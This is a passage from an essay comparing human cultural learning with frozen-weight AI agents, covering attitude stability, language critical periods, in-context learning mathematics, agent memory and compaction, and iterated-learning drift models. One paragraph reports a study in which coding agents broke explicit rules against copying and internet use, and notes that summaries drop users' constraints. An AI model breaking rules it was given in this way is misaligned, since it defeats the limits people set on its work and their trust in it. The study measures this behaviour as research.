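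Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, argue that the two sides disagree less than they seem to, because both had been asking whether adults change instead of how much. Let *D* be the share of all variation in answers that comes from stable differences between people, and *C* the share that comes from lasting change within people during the panel. They calculate:

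*ω* = *C* / (*C* + *D*)

Across 609 questions from seven surveys, lasting change during the panel typically accounted for about a tenth of the systematic variation, which excludes passing fluctuations and errors. The median share, *ω*, was 0.094, and the highest was 0.26.

Panel length explains part of the earlier disagreement, because slow change that can't be seen over four years can be clear over twenty. When Edelmann and colleagues removed each person's final wave and recalculated, *ω* usually fell, so longer observation does uncover more change on the same question.

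How much people update also depends on the kind of attitude. The questions with *ω* above 0.20 tended to be about life satisfaction, personal finances or confidence in particular leaders, and in many cases the thing people were judging had changed. For example, confidence in the American executive branch showed strong updating in the one panel where the presidency changed hands between the first two waves. Questions about religious identification, gender roles and civil liberties had *ω* close to zero. These topics are much closer to what people usually mean by values, so the values most relevant to the analogy seem to be among the more settled parts of a person's culture.

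An *ω* of 0.094 does not mean that nine-tenths of a person's outlook dates from childhood, because someone who joins a panel at sixty brings forty years of adult experience, all of which counts as a stable difference between people. The straight-line assumption also hides some real change. If a person converts to a religion at thirty and leaves it at forty-five, those changes may show up mostly as noise. In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) used two long German panels and concluded that values keep developing in adulthood, though more slowly. That is probably the best short summary of the survey evidence as a whole.

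### Sensitive periods

If early experience has such lasting effects, there may be a sensitive period for culture, a stretch of development when exposure to a culture changes the brain more than it does later. Researchers can look for one by studying immigrants, who encounter a new culture at different ages. But people who immigrated as children have often lived in the country longer too, so a simple comparison can't separate the effect of age at arrival from the effect of time spent there.

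Cheung, Chudek and Heine (2011), in *Evidence for a Sensitive Period for Acculturation*, surveyed 232 Hong Kong immigrants to Vancouver who had arrived between the ages of 1 and 50 and had lived in Canada for 2 to 39 years. Participants rated statements such as "I enjoy typical North American jokes and humor". Those who had arrived before the age of about 14.5 identified more with Canadian culture the longer they had lived there, but extra years made no significant difference for those who had arrived later. Identification with Chinese culture did not depend on either age at arrival or time in Canada.

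Cheung and colleagues fitted a steady decline in the rate of acculturation, and 14.5 is the age at which the rate stopped being statistically different from zero. A larger sample could have put that age later even if people acculturated in the same way. Each person also answered only one questionnaire, and children who immigrate go to local schools, which most adults do not. When researchers later surveyed 569 immigrants to the United States online, they again found less acculturation among people who had arrived older, but no similar window in the early teens.

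Young adults can still take in some of a new culture. *Influence of acculturation on the ERP correlates of self- and other-referencing* (Gilliam, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research that followed Chinese students in the United States for 16 months. As the students' orientation towards American culture changed, so did how much it helped them remember words to relate those words to themselves or to someone close. This link appeared when the researchers compared each student with their own earlier results, but not when they compared different students at one time, so Cheung and colleagues' design might miss such changes in adults.

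For language, the samples are far larger. In *A critical period for second language acquisition* (2018), Hartshorne, Tenenbaum and Pinker drew 669,498 usable participants with an online grammar quiz that tried to guess where they came from. They wanted to know when the ability to learn grammar declines, which is different from how well people end up speaking. If the ability collapsed at 15 and mastering a language took ten years, anyone who began after the age of 5 would fall short, even though children of 6 would still be learning as well as ever. By separating current age, age at first exposure and years of experience, they estimated that the ability holds up until age 17.4 and then declines steadily.

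Researchers soon disputed the precise age. *Critical Period Claim Revisited* (2022) reanalysed the data and attributed the sharp cut-off to the way the original study modelled learning. A continuous decline fitted better for people who grew up with English alone, for bilinguals, and for those who moved early to an English-speaking country. But an analysis that added another 466,607 people supported a sharp drop. Results also depend on the kind of test. In *Is Adult Second Language Acquisition Defective?*, adult learners did much worse than native speakers at judging whether sentences were grammatical, but nearly as well at matching sentences to pictures. Most adult learners may therefore understand a language well while missing details that carry little meaning.

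The decline is well supported, but its cause is unknown. Tenenbaum told MIT News that it could be biological, or could arise because people in many societies leave home and start work at about that age. Adults outperform children in the first months of a language course, perhaps because they use deliberate strategies and knowledge of their first language. So a drop with age in learning grammar or values is not by itself a measure of synaptic plasticity.

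### Cohort replacement

A society can change a great deal even if its adults do not. Suppose adults never change their minds about some custom. The adult population consists of sixty yearly cohorts of equal size, and 80 per cent of each cohort supports the custom. From now on, only 20 per cent of each new cohort supports it. Every year the oldest cohort dies and a new one comes of age, so support falls by one percentage point. After thirty years it is down to 50 per cent.

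Sociologists call this cohort replacement. Kiley and Vaisey think it explains most of the recent change in American views on legalising marijuana, where they found that adults' own views changed only slightly. On gay marriage, by contrast, many adults changed their minds. The fall in support for banning interracial marriage probably came from both replacement and adults changing their minds. In a population like the one above, only half of all adults are replaced in thirty years, so replacement alone could have removed that support only if nearly all of it came from the older half.

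Underwood, Kiley and colleagues (2022), in *Cohort Succession Explains Most Change in Literary Culture*, compared how well a writer's year of birth and a book's year of publication explained differences among 10,830 works of fiction published between 1880 and 1999. If writers form their habits early, rather than continuing to respond to current events and fashions, year of birth should explain more. Of the variation that time could explain, 54.7 per cent was explained better by year of birth. Writers did change over their careers, but the pace fell steeply as they aged.

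Any such percentage depends on assumptions. Vaisey (2023) points out in *Cohorts and Cultural Change* that researchers want to separate the effects of age, current events and cohort, but have only two independent facts to do it with. For example, a writer born in 1900 who published in 1940 must have been about forty at the time, so her age adds no independent information. A difference that looks like an effect of her generation could therefore be partly the combined effect of her age and the events of the time.

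Basic values may also behave differently from literary style. Smallenbroek and Stanciu followed 10,860 Dutch adults aged 25 to 70 between 2008 and 2019 (*Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*) and found few differences between cohorts but some between age groups. If each generation goes through the same changes as it ages, the society's values stay the same overall. The Dutch data are some evidence against giving cohort replacement a large role in every kind of cultural change, though there is a stronger case for its role in changing particular opinions and practices.

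### Settled adults and frozen models

A person with settled dispositions partly resembles a model with frozen weights. In the equation *y*ₜ = *U* + *v*ₜ, the baseline *U* stays fixed while passing influences *v*ₜ shift the answer *y*ₜ, much as the text in the context window changes a frozen model's output. When the influence ends, the answer returns to the baseline. This describes adults rather well for many values over a few years, so the contrast between a plastic human and a frozen model is weaker than the word "lifelong" implies.

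Adults still differ from frozen weights because an adult's baseline can move, whereas frozen weights stay the same in any circumstances. Edelmann and colleagues leave open whether adults become less able or willing to change, or just rarely encounter anything that would change them. Vaisey and Kiley likewise allow that settled attitudes can change permanently if circumstances do. Panel studies from fairly stable, wealthy countries provide little evidence of how far people would move in a revolution or a long war.

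The larger difference is between populations. A human society constantly gains children, whose values and habits have not settled yet. They form their baselines from what their elders and friends now believe, and later pass on something slightly different. Starting another thousand copies of a frozen model adds no such members, because every copy begins with the same dispositions. A copy can read notes that earlier copies left, but the notes do not form its baseline as childhood forms a person's. The closest equivalent to a new generation would be a successor model with newly trained weights.

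Premise 2 is therefore true, but it puts too much emphasis on adults' plasticity, since young people's plasticity probably matters more for many values.

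## What a model with frozen weights can learn while in use

Premise 3 of the argument against the analogy is that a deployed agent stores new culture only in text outside its weights. The premise is limited to new culture because a model has already learned a great deal of older culture in training, including people's languages, manners, jokes and moral arguments. As an indication of how much, *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* reports that leading models score above 90 per cent on a set of graduate-level science questions on which experts with doctorates score about 70.

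This older culture lets a short note change a model's behavior a great deal. The instruction "Answer like a Victorian butler" changes a model's vocabulary, its deference and what it treats as proper to mention, because the weights already encode many stories about butlers. A reader who had never heard of butlers would need pages of explanation to do the same. So some of what looks like new culture in an agent's notes is probably selected from the old culture in its weights.

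The weights of some deployed models do change. According to Letta, a company that builds memory software for agents, the code editor Cursor keeps updating the model that completes its users' lines of code. Each update changes the model for every user at once, though, and most deployed models are not updated this way.

### One cycle of learning

Suppose an agent answers guests' emails for a hotel. On Monday, the manager tells it never to use the word "problem" with a guest.

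The message enters the context window as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model converts each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers, producing new numbers called activations. In each layer, a step called attention adds information from earlier tokens to the numbers for each token, and the frozen weights determine how much comes from each earlier token. When the agent later writes to a guest about a broken shower, the manager's message contributes to the activations behind each new word, so the agent is much less likely to write "problem", even though its weights have not changed.

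The agent can lose part of the lesson even at this stage. Letta points out that models reason less well as the context window fills up. Using new material is also harder than repeating it. *CL-bench* (2026) tested models on 1,899 tasks that depended on new knowledge supplied in the context, and the best model at the time, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7 per cent. Several generations of models have come out since, so that figure is a poor guide to current performance.

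By Wednesday, the window is nearly full. In a process called compaction, the software asks the model to summarise its work, deletes the rest and continues from the summary. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested what survives this process. They had agents rebuild existing programs under three rules: do not copy the original, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. Although the agents were explicitly asked to include lasting constraints in each summary, the first summary left out about one of the three rules on average, and the tenth left out about two. Each summary draws on the one before, so a lost rule is not restored. Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.5 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.7.

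Cheating in these runs began before the first summary, so losing a rule did not explain breaking it. But the researchers found a similar weakness in 44 coding sessions with real users. Summaries left out 6 per cent of the users' requirements for what to build, and about 36 per cent of their instructions on how to work or what to leave alone. The likely reason is that an agent can reread a half-finished program to see what it is building, but no file records the user's request not to touch something. Like most norms, the hotel manager's rule is the kind of instruction that summaries omit more often.

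Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment*, found a somewhat different pattern when they questioned a small model about ten long, simulated software conversations. With the whole conversation in its context, the model answered 90 per cent of the questions correctly. This fell to 43 per cent after one round of summarising and further work, and to 37 per cent after three rounds. Users' preferences survived better than facts about the project, at 62 per cent against 32. However, the model could answer 32 per cent of the preference questions with no context at all, compared with 8 per cent of those about project facts, so some preferences may have seemed to survive because they matched what the model would do anyway.

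Repeating a lesson delays the loss only briefly. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) describes agents that saw ten invented facts once, in a file that the experimenters then deleted. The agents' summaries nearly always omitted the whole list, and the rest included all of it. In one run, a search happened to bring the facts back into the context. The next two summaries contained all ten facts, but the one after that contained none.

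A careful hotel agent would have copied the manager's rule into its memory store on Monday, but later rewriting of the store can still damage the rule. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) followed a list of lessons that a small model kept revising as it learned household tasks. An early version included the useful general point that cooling or cleaning an object takes fewer steps than heating it. By stage 200, that point had disappeared, and 21 of the 38 items opened with near-identical advice to shine a desk lamp on objects, which applied to only 8 of the 48 test tasks.

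On Friday, the agent starts a new session, and nothing remains of Monday's activations. If it opens a memory file containing the manager's rule, the rule affects its replies again. If it opens the wrong file, it may well use the word "problem" when it writes to the guest with the broken shower.

### What current products keep

Claude Code works in much this way. According to Anthropic, it keeps an index of its own notes and loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever comes first, when a conversation starts. It opens the detailed notes only when it needs them, and it doesn't record anything it can work out from the code. Instructions that a user gives only in conversation can be lost at compaction, but the project's main instruction file survives because the software rereads it from disk. Anthropic does not guarantee that the model will follow even those instructions, and if two instructions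 conflict, the model may pick one arbitrarily.

ChatGPT's memory has gone further towards automatic rewriting. OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains that from 2024 the program saved separate facts, mostly in response to strong cues such as a request to remember something. These facts went out of date, so a user who had mentioned being in Singapore might still get suggestions for restaurants there after flying home. In 2025, OpenAI added a background process that uses past chats to write an overall description of the user. The 2026 version also updates that description as time passes, so that a planned trip is later recorded as a past one.

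According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, factual recall in OpenAI's own tests rose from 67.9 per cent in 2025 to 82.8 per cent in 2026, and adherence to preferences rose from 55.3 to 71.3 per cent. The improvement is large, but the newer system still failed more than a quarter of the preference tests.

OpenAI calls the background process "dreaming", which suggests memory consolidation during human sleep, but the process produces more text and leaves the weights unchanged. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company may also use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models, unless the user turns this off. A custom could reach a later model's weights by this slower route, but the model that first picked it up would not change.

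### Whether context acts like a change of weights

Some mathematical results seem to undermine the contrast between learning from context and learning through weight changes. If reading a note has the same effect as changing the weights, perhaps a frozen model has a kind of plasticity.

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, studied models that see a few worked examples and must answer a new case. Suppose the examples are 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, and the new case is 3. An ordinary way to learn the rule is gradient descent, the procedure behind most training, which nudges the weights in whatever direction reduces the error. For a simple model that multiplies its input *x* by a weight *W*, one step changes the weight by:

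Δ*W* = −(*η*/*N*) Σ (*Wx*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)*x*ᵢ

Here *N* is the number of examples, *y*ᵢ is the right answer for *x*ᵢ, and *η* sets the size of the step. If *W* starts at 0, the sum is (−2 × 1) + (−4 × 2) = −10, so with *η* = 0.4 the weight rises by 2. The model now doubles its input, so it outputs 6.

von Oswald and colleagues proved that a simplified attention layer can produce the same answer as this step without changing any weights. They also trained such layers on many small problems and found that the layers came to work in almost exactly this way. Their proof leaves out a standard part of real attention and covers only problems of this numerical kind, and they expected it to explain a limited part of what language models do.

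Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved something more general. In a typical model, each attention step feeds into a small ordinary network. Let *W* be the first set of weights in that network, *x* the token that the model is working on, and *C* the context. Let *A*(*x*) be what attention passes on without the context and *A*(*C*, *x*) what it passes on with it. If *T* is the output of the attention step and the network together, then:

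*T*(*W*; *C*, *x*) = *T*(*W* + Δ*W*; *x*)

Δ*W* = *W*[*A*(*C*, *x*) − *A*(*x*)] *A*(*x*)ᵀ / ‖*A*(*x*)‖²

In words, the original weights with the context give exactly the same output as slightly different weights without it. The second line gives the smallest change that achieves this. The superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row, and the double bars denote the column's length as a vector.

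The formula is easier to follow with single numbers. Let *W* be 3, and suppose attention passes on 2 without the note and 4 with it. The note raises the result from 3 × 2 = 6 to 3 × 4 = 12. Without the note, a weight of 6 would also give 12, so reading the note is equivalent to raising the weight by 3. The formula gives the same increase: 3 × (4 − 2) × 2 / 2² = 3.

Dherin and colleagues confirmed the equivalence in a ten-layer model, where the two calculations differed by about a millionth. The implied changes also reduced errors in a similar way to actual training on the same examples. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extended the result to other token positions within and between layers.

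The equivalence holds, but it does not give the model a lasting memory. No computer carries out the change Δ*W*, which only describes the effect of text still in the window. If someone deletes the note, *A*(*C*, *x*) becomes equal to *A*(*x*), so the bracket and Δ*W* both become zero.

The change also differs from token to token. Suppose that for another token, attention passes on 5 without the note and 6 with it. The equivalent weight is then 18/5 = 3.6, an increase of 0.6 instead of 3. Real weights are large grids of numbers, and one change can work for several tokens, but Dherin and colleagues conclude that a single fixed change generally cannot reproduce a context's effect exactly. They did compute an approximate fixed change for a one-layer model on simple numerical problems. Writing such a change into the weights would make the lesson last, but the weights would no longer be frozen.

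The equation also doesn't prove that the model has learned anything useful, since it holds for any text and any weights, even the random ones that a network has before training. Experiments disagree about whether the implied change resembles learning. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, compared in-context learning with gradient descent in LLaMa-7B, a model trained on ordinary text, and found that they changed its outputs differently.

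The objection therefore refutes the view that context is too weak to matter, which the commenter who wrote of "zero neuroplasticity" held. While a note is in the context window, it can change behaviour as much as some weight changes would. But premise 3 is about where an agent stores new culture, and the mathematics does not refute it.

### Whether long contexts could replace weight updates

A temporary effect might be enough if the text could always stay in the context window. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes sharp disagreement in the field about this. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning, or lasting updates during use, a "huge huge problem", and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought the problem might be easier than it seems. The researcher Nathan Lambert expected larger systems to achieve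 the same result without a special method.

*Prosaic Continual Learning* argues for storing what a model learns as text, and supports this with a rough estimate. Suppose half of a million-token context window is reserved for the current task. If an agent does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of lasting memories after each, the other half fills up in fifty days. By about then, the developer will have released a better model, which can compress the old notes and continue from them. The agent can also keep longer documents on disk and consult them when needed. On this view, people need to change their synapses because they can keep so little in mind at once, while a model with a huge window doesn't need to change its weights. By the essay's own account, the model itself becomes more capable only when the next version arrives.

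Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, argue that stored text is an inefficient way to learn rules. Imagine a specialised field with 100 basic concepts, where each task combines two of them. There are 4,950 possible pairs. An agent with frozen weights can look up any pair in its notes, and for the rest it has to infer the rule from the examples it retrieves. Let *a* be the highest accuracy it can reach on pairs that are not in its notes. To reach an overall accuracy of *t* across *N* pairs, it needs at least this many stored examples:

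*n* ≥ *N*(*t* − *a*) / (1 − *a*)

If *a* is 0.6 and the target is 0.9, the agent needs 3,713 examples, three-quarters of all the pairs. A suitable learner that can change its weights may need far fewer, because the number depends on the complexity of the rule, not the number of pairs. But if the frozen model can infer the rule from a few examples well enough to raise *a* to at least 0.9, the formula requires no stored pairs beyond those few. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this, and they expect *a* to be low for material that was rare or absent in training, such as one company's legal conventions.

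Given the theorem, the dispute is now about how well frozen models can infer new rules, and models keep getting better at that. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that there may be a limit, because context can only recombine concepts already in the weights. It cites an experiment from Google's work on Nested Learning in which a model learned two little-known languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other from its context. The model forgot much of the first language once the second was introduced.

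Direct comparisons have had mixed results. Dennis and colleagues also trained their small model on facts from the conversations, and it then answered 80 per cent of the questions with no context, compared with 37 per cent after three rounds of summarising. Some of that advantage may have come from extracting the facts from the full transcripts, whereas each new summary could use only the previous summary and the latest work. In *Externalise the Memory* (2026), an agent with fixed weights succeeded nearly three times as often when it could retrieve past experience, while several attempts to train the same experience into weights barely helped. *Route to Remember* (2026) found that memory in weights worked well for recent facts but deteriorated as they aged, and that a model relying on it couldn't recognise when it had never been given a piece of information.

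These results favour combining learning from context with updates to the weights. Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026) also favour this in *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents*. They propose that agents learn quickly from context and occasionally transfer general lessons into the weights, much as the hippocampus and neocortex divide the work.

A frozen model can learn a custom from text most easily when it already understands the ideas involved. A rule like the hotel manager's combines ideas that any current model understands, so a sentence can convey it. Text can also convey most norms and values that people can put into words, at least as far as conduct goes. It works least well for skills that the model lacks and cannot infer from examples, the kind that took the sighted Braille readers months of practice. A population of agents could therefore develop new norms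 through notes more easily than new abilities.

### How much the text can hold

By a rough calculation, what a person learns in a lifetime would fill about sixty context windows of a million tokens each. The model that Dennis and colleagues used chooses each token from about 152,000 possibilities, so specifying one takes about 17 bits. A million tokens therefore take up about 17 million bits, or 2 megabytes. In 1986, the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated that people learn and retain about a billion bits over a lifetime, or 125 megabytes.

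Neither number is exact. Seventeen bits is a maximum, since the next word in real text is often easy to guess. Landauer's lifetime total is a crude estimate based on how much people retained in memory experiments. The size of a note is also a poor measure of its effect, because a few tokens can call up a great deal of knowledge from the weights, as in the butler example.

The memory store has no comparable limit. A one-terabyte disk could hold Landauer's lifetime total 8,000 times over. But stored text affects an agent only when the agent reads it back into its context. The notes that Claude Code loads automatically amount to at most a five-thousandth of Landauer's total, and the agent has to look for any other stored text.

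Xu and colleagues compare this to a diary. A person has to look up a lesson they have only written down, but a lesson they have absorbed is available everywhere. People also forget things they once knew well, but someone who has learned good manners can use them without first thinking about whether the occasion calls for them. An agent has to recognise that a note might be relevant before reading it.

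### The comparison with amnesia

People with anterograde amnesia, who cannot form new lasting memories of events, are the nearest human case to a model with frozen weights. The best-known patient, H.M., had much of his hippocampus removed on both sides in 1953 to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards, he could hold a conversation and remember much of his earlier life, but he forgot new people and events soon after his attention moved on.

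He could still learn some things. The psychologist Brenda Milner asked him to trace the outline of a star while watching his hand in a mirror, which is difficult. He improved steadily over three days, although he never remembered having tried it before. Another patient, K.C., damaged his brain in a motorcycle accident and could not recall a single event from his life. Endel Tulving and his colleagues still taught him new three-word sentences through many repetitions, and he knew many of them a year later. Both men presumably learned through changes to synapses in undamaged parts of the brain.

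Notes can help such patients keep track of names, appointments and whether they have taken their medicine. But notes could not have taught H.M. to trace the star, and K.C. could have learned from a note that he had been to a party without recovering the experience. A patient also has to remember that the notes exist and trust them.

Unlike either man, a frozen model learns nothing from repetition alone. The hotel agent could avoid the word "problem" in ten thousand emails without forming a habit that would outlast its notes, whereas H.M.'s practice had a lasting effect on him even though he could not recall it. People also learn many customs gradually through repetition, like the child who remembers a rule about table manners but none of the dinners where it was taught.

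In other respects, the model is much better off. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* estimates that a window of 128,000 tokens holds the equivalent of a 300-page book. At that rate, a million tokens would hold well over 2,000 pages, whereas people can keep only a handful of items in mind at once. The model can read its notes in seconds, and a standing instruction like Anthropic's means it doesn't have to remember that they exist. It can also use notes that it did not write. H.M. could not have read a stranger's diary and taken over the stranger's job within hours, but one copy of a model can take over from another in roughly that way.

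## How a fixed starting bias limits drift

According to premise 4, where a population stores its culture affects how that culture drifts. Boyd and Richerson's 1976 model cannot be used to test this because it leaves out the learner. In later models, a custom passes from one learner to the next, and drift depends heavily on the prior, the bias a learner brings to new evidence. Frozen weights give every copy of an AI model the same prior for as long as it is in use. A person's prior comes partly from what they have already learned, so human culture can change it.

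### Where a chain of learners ends up

People learn a language from others who once learned it themselves. In 2001, Simon Kirby, who studies how languages evolve, described this process with the iterated learning model. The first learner sees some examples, infers a rule and produces new examples. The next learner sees only those new examples and does the same. The model can also describe greetings, table manners or notes that agents leave for one another.

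*Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) works out where such a chain ends up if the learners are Bayesian, meaning that they weigh evidence by the rules of probability. For example, people in a village might greet either the eldest person first (norm A) or the nearest person first (norm B). Before seeing any greetings, a newcomer thinks A is 70 per cent likely, which is her prior. After watching a greeting, she uses Bayes' rule to calculate a new probability for each norm, called the posterior. She then samples from the posterior, so if A now has a probability of 90 per cent, she has a 90 per cent chance of adopting it.

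If every learner has the same prior and samples in this way, the chain eventually forgets where it started. The probability that a learner holds a norm comes to equal the prior probability of that norm. The central step of the proof is short. Let *h* be a norm and *d* an observation, and suppose that the earlier learners hold the norms in the same proportions as the prior. If *P*(*d*) is how often each observation then occurs, the next learner adopts *h* with probability:

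Σ *P*(*h*|*d*) *P*(*d*) = *P*(*h*)

Summing over everything the learner might see gives the prior again, so proportions that match the prior stay the same. Other proportions move towards the prior, because the starting norm influences the chain only once, while the prior influences it at every step. The proof also requires that learners can sometimes get from any norm to any other.

Griffiths and Kalish stress that a prior need not be innate. It covers everything that makes one idea easier to adopt than another, including experience from other areas of life. By that definition, a model's weights supply a prior, even though they come from training on human culture.

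### An illustration with two norms

How quickly a chain returns to the prior depends on how much each learner sees. In an invented example, the prior for A is 0.7, and villagers' mistakes make 5 per cent of greetings misleading to an observer. We also assume for now that the eldest person is never the nearest, so every greeting is informative.

A learner who starts with a 70 per cent probability for A raises it to 98 per cent after seeing one greeting that fits A, or lowers it to 11 per cent after seeing one that fits B. If the previous learner held B, the new learner adopts A with probability 0.05 × 0.98 + 0.95 × 0.11, or about 0.153. The same calculation gives a probability of 0.065 that a learner adopts B when the previous learner held A.

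In the long run, learners in the chain hold A 0.153 / (0.153 + 0.065), or 70 per cent, of the time, as the theorem requires. The gap between the current probability of A and 70 per cent shrinks by 0.153 + 0.065, or 22 per cent, each generation, so it halves about every 2.8 generations. If the chain starts with B, the chance that a learner holds A is 15 per cent after one generation, 37 per cent after three and 64 per cent after ten.

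The probability that the village follows each norm settles over time, but a single chain keeps switching between the norms. It stays on A for about 15 generations on average and on B for between six and seven. Someone who watched only one stretch of B could easily think the village had abandoned A for good.

If each learner sees three greetings instead of one, the chain still ends up holding A 70 per cent of the time, but the half-life rises to about 21.5 generations. The three greetings are usually the same, and together they almost completely outweigh the prior. The average stretch on B lasts about 45 generations.

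Richer memory therefore weakens the pull of fixed weights but doesn't change which norm they favour. Agents that pass on full and accurate notes could stay away from that norm for much longer than agents that pass on a single line. But an agent's generations may be very short. If a new session starts from the last one's notes ten times a day, 21.5 generations take about two days, whereas even 2.8 human generations take 70 years at 25 years each.

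### How a weak bias can produce a near-universal norm

Some learners want to be right as often as possible, so they adopt whichever norm has the higher posterior probability instead of sampling. This small change greatly alters the result.

In the village, where every greeting is informative, a learner of this kind copies whichever norm a single greeting fits. It gives A a probability of 98 per cent after a greeting that fits A and 11 per cent after one that fits B, and it adopts A only when that probability is above half. Slips are equally common in both directions, so the chain holds A only half the time and the prior has no effect.

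Now suppose the eldest person is also the nearest in half of all greetings. Those greetings fit both norms, so a learner who sees one must rely on her prior, which favours A, and she picks A every time. Griffiths and Kalish's formulas show that learners in the chain then hold A about 95 per cent of the time. The result is the same for any prior above 0.5 and below 0.95, so a 51 per cent preference for A has the same effect as a 90 per cent one.

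Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths, in *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, found much larger amplification in a model of grammar. In one version of their model, each of four verbs takes one of four endings, which makes 256 possible languages. Four of these are completely regular, with the same ending on every verb. The learners had only a slight preference for regularity, which gave the four regular languages a combined prior probability of 2.3 per cent. When each learner heard ten examples and picked the likeliest language, the chain's language was regular 58 per cent of the time. With only three examples, it was regular 84 per cent of the time.

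Regular languages persist because one example is enough to preserve the rule, whereas an irregular verb is passed on only if the learner happens to hear that verb. The same may be true of customs, since a short set of notes can preserve "always use first names" more easily than a list of which customers prefer a title.

These results make it hard to infer the strength of a bias from the culture it produces. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* points out that the two may even be unrelated, since weak biases can make a feature almost universal. If language models behave like these learners, a population of agents could settle firmly on a norm that each copy only slightly prefers. A developer who tested one copy would probably miss the preference.

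### When the bias is itself learned

So far, the prior has been assumed to be fixed. That assumption fits frozen weights but not people, who learn much of their prior from others, particularly as children. If Heyes is right that people also learn ways of learning, these change the prior too.

A small extension of the two-norm example illustrates the effect. Let *p* be the prior for A, and let *X* be 1 if the last learner held A and 0 if the last learner held B. In each generation, the prior moves a small share *δ* of the way towards the norm that the last learner held:

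*p*′ = *p* + *δ*(*X* − *p*)

With *p* at 0.7 and *δ* at 0.01, a learner who holds A raises the next prior to 0.703, and one who holds B lowers it to 0.693. Because the chain holds A about 70 per cent of the time, the average change is 0.7 × 0.003 − 0.3 × 0.007, which is zero. (It is not exactly zero while the norms are still catching up with a change in the prior, but it stays small.)

As a result, nothing brings the prior back to 0.7. If it drifts to 0.6 by chance, the chain begins to hold A about 60 per cent of the time, and the average change is close to zero there too. Given long enough, the prior will drift close to 0 or 1, and which one it reaches depends largely on chance.

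This is the best formal argument for premise 4. A fixed prior gives the culture a point to return to, which it loses if the prior learns from the culture. The argument depends more on whether learning one custom changes how people or agents learn the next than on whether customs are stored in brain tissue or text. Notes do not change an agent's frozen weights, but they can change how it interprets later notes, so the contrast between fixed and learning priors is less sharp in practice than in the formula.

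Human genes might still set a slower, outer limit on drift. Suppose that the genes favour a prior of 0.6 and move each new generation's prior one five-hundredth of the way back towards it. On average, a gap would then halve in about 350 generations, or nearly 9,000 years, and culture could drift a long way in that time.

Models in which genes and language evolve together suggest that a genetic bias can be weak even when the feature it favours is nearly universal. *How Culture and Biology Interact to Shape Language and the Language Faculty* describes a model by Thompson, Kirby and Smith in which learners inherit a set of genes, perhaps a hundred, that determines how strongly they favour one of two types of language. Learners have more offspring when more of the population speaks their type. *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* reports two runs of the model, one starting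 with learners who could acquire only the favoured type and the other with learners who had no preference. Both runs ended with a very weak genetic bias, yet almost everyone spoke the favoured type.

*Innateness and culture in the evolution of language* (2007), the later journal version of Dowman and colleagues' work, argues that if a weak bias and a strong one lead to the same language, natural selection favors neither, and the genes that set the bias's strength are free to drift. So a weak genetic bias might still constrain culture fairly strongly if learners tend to pick the most likely option. These models cover single features of language, and nobody knows how many human values work this way.

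### Chance and bias in a population

In a chain, each learner has one teacher. Agents in a population can learn from many others, and chance affects who learns from whom. Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, models this with *N* agents that must name an object. Each agent has a probability for every possible label. At each step, a random speaker draws a label from its own probabilities, and a random listener adjusts towards what it hears:

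*x*_L′ = (1 − *α*)*x*_L + *αy*

Here *x*_L is the listener's set of probabilities and *y* is the message, coded as 1 for the spoken label and 0 for the others. The adaptation rate *α* sets how far the listener's probabilities move toward the message. If a listener is evenly split between "dog" and "cat" and *α* is 0.5, hearing "dog" once raises its probability for "dog" to 0.75. When it later speaks, it will probably repeat "dog", and the next listener will treat that as evidence, even though no agent had a reason to prefer the word.

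Tanaka compares this with agents that share their full probabilities instead of a single word. If all of them start evenly split, they stay that way forever. Speaking one word at a time adds chance, and chance alone is enough to produce agreement. To measure agreement, Tanaka averages the agents' probabilities for each label, squares the averages and adds them up. With two labels, this total, *U*, is 0.5 when the population is evenly split and 1 when everyone agrees. On average, a spoken word raises *U* by this much more than sharing the full probabilities would:

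(*α*²/*N*²)(1 − Σ*x*_S²)

The sum is of the squares of the speaker's probabilities. For 24 evenly split agents with *α* at 0.5, the increase is only about 0.0002, but it is positive whenever the speaker is at all uncertain, so it accumulates.

The characteristic time for the population to agree is *mN*²/*α*² interactions, where *m* is the number of labels the speaker draws per message. For the same 24 agents and one label per message, that is 576 / 0.25, or 2,304 interactions, so each agent listens about 96 times. By then, the gap between *U* and full agreement has fallen to about 37 per cent of its original size. Doubling the number of agents quadruples the time. Longer messages also slow agreement, because several draws represent the speaker's probabilities more accurately than one.

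So far, no label has had an advantage. Tanaka then adds a slight bias, *h*, which multiplies the odds that a speaker chooses the favoured label by e^*h*. From an even start, the chance that the favoured label wins is roughly:

1 / (1 + e^(−*mNh*/*α*))

When *h* = 0.01, an evenly split speaker chooses the favoured label 50.25 per cent of the time. With one label per message and *α* at 0.5, the favoured label wins about 54 per cent of the time among 8 agents and almost always among 800. Luck mainly determines which label wins in groups smaller than around *α*/(*mh*) agents, which is 50 here, and bias mainly determines it in larger groups.

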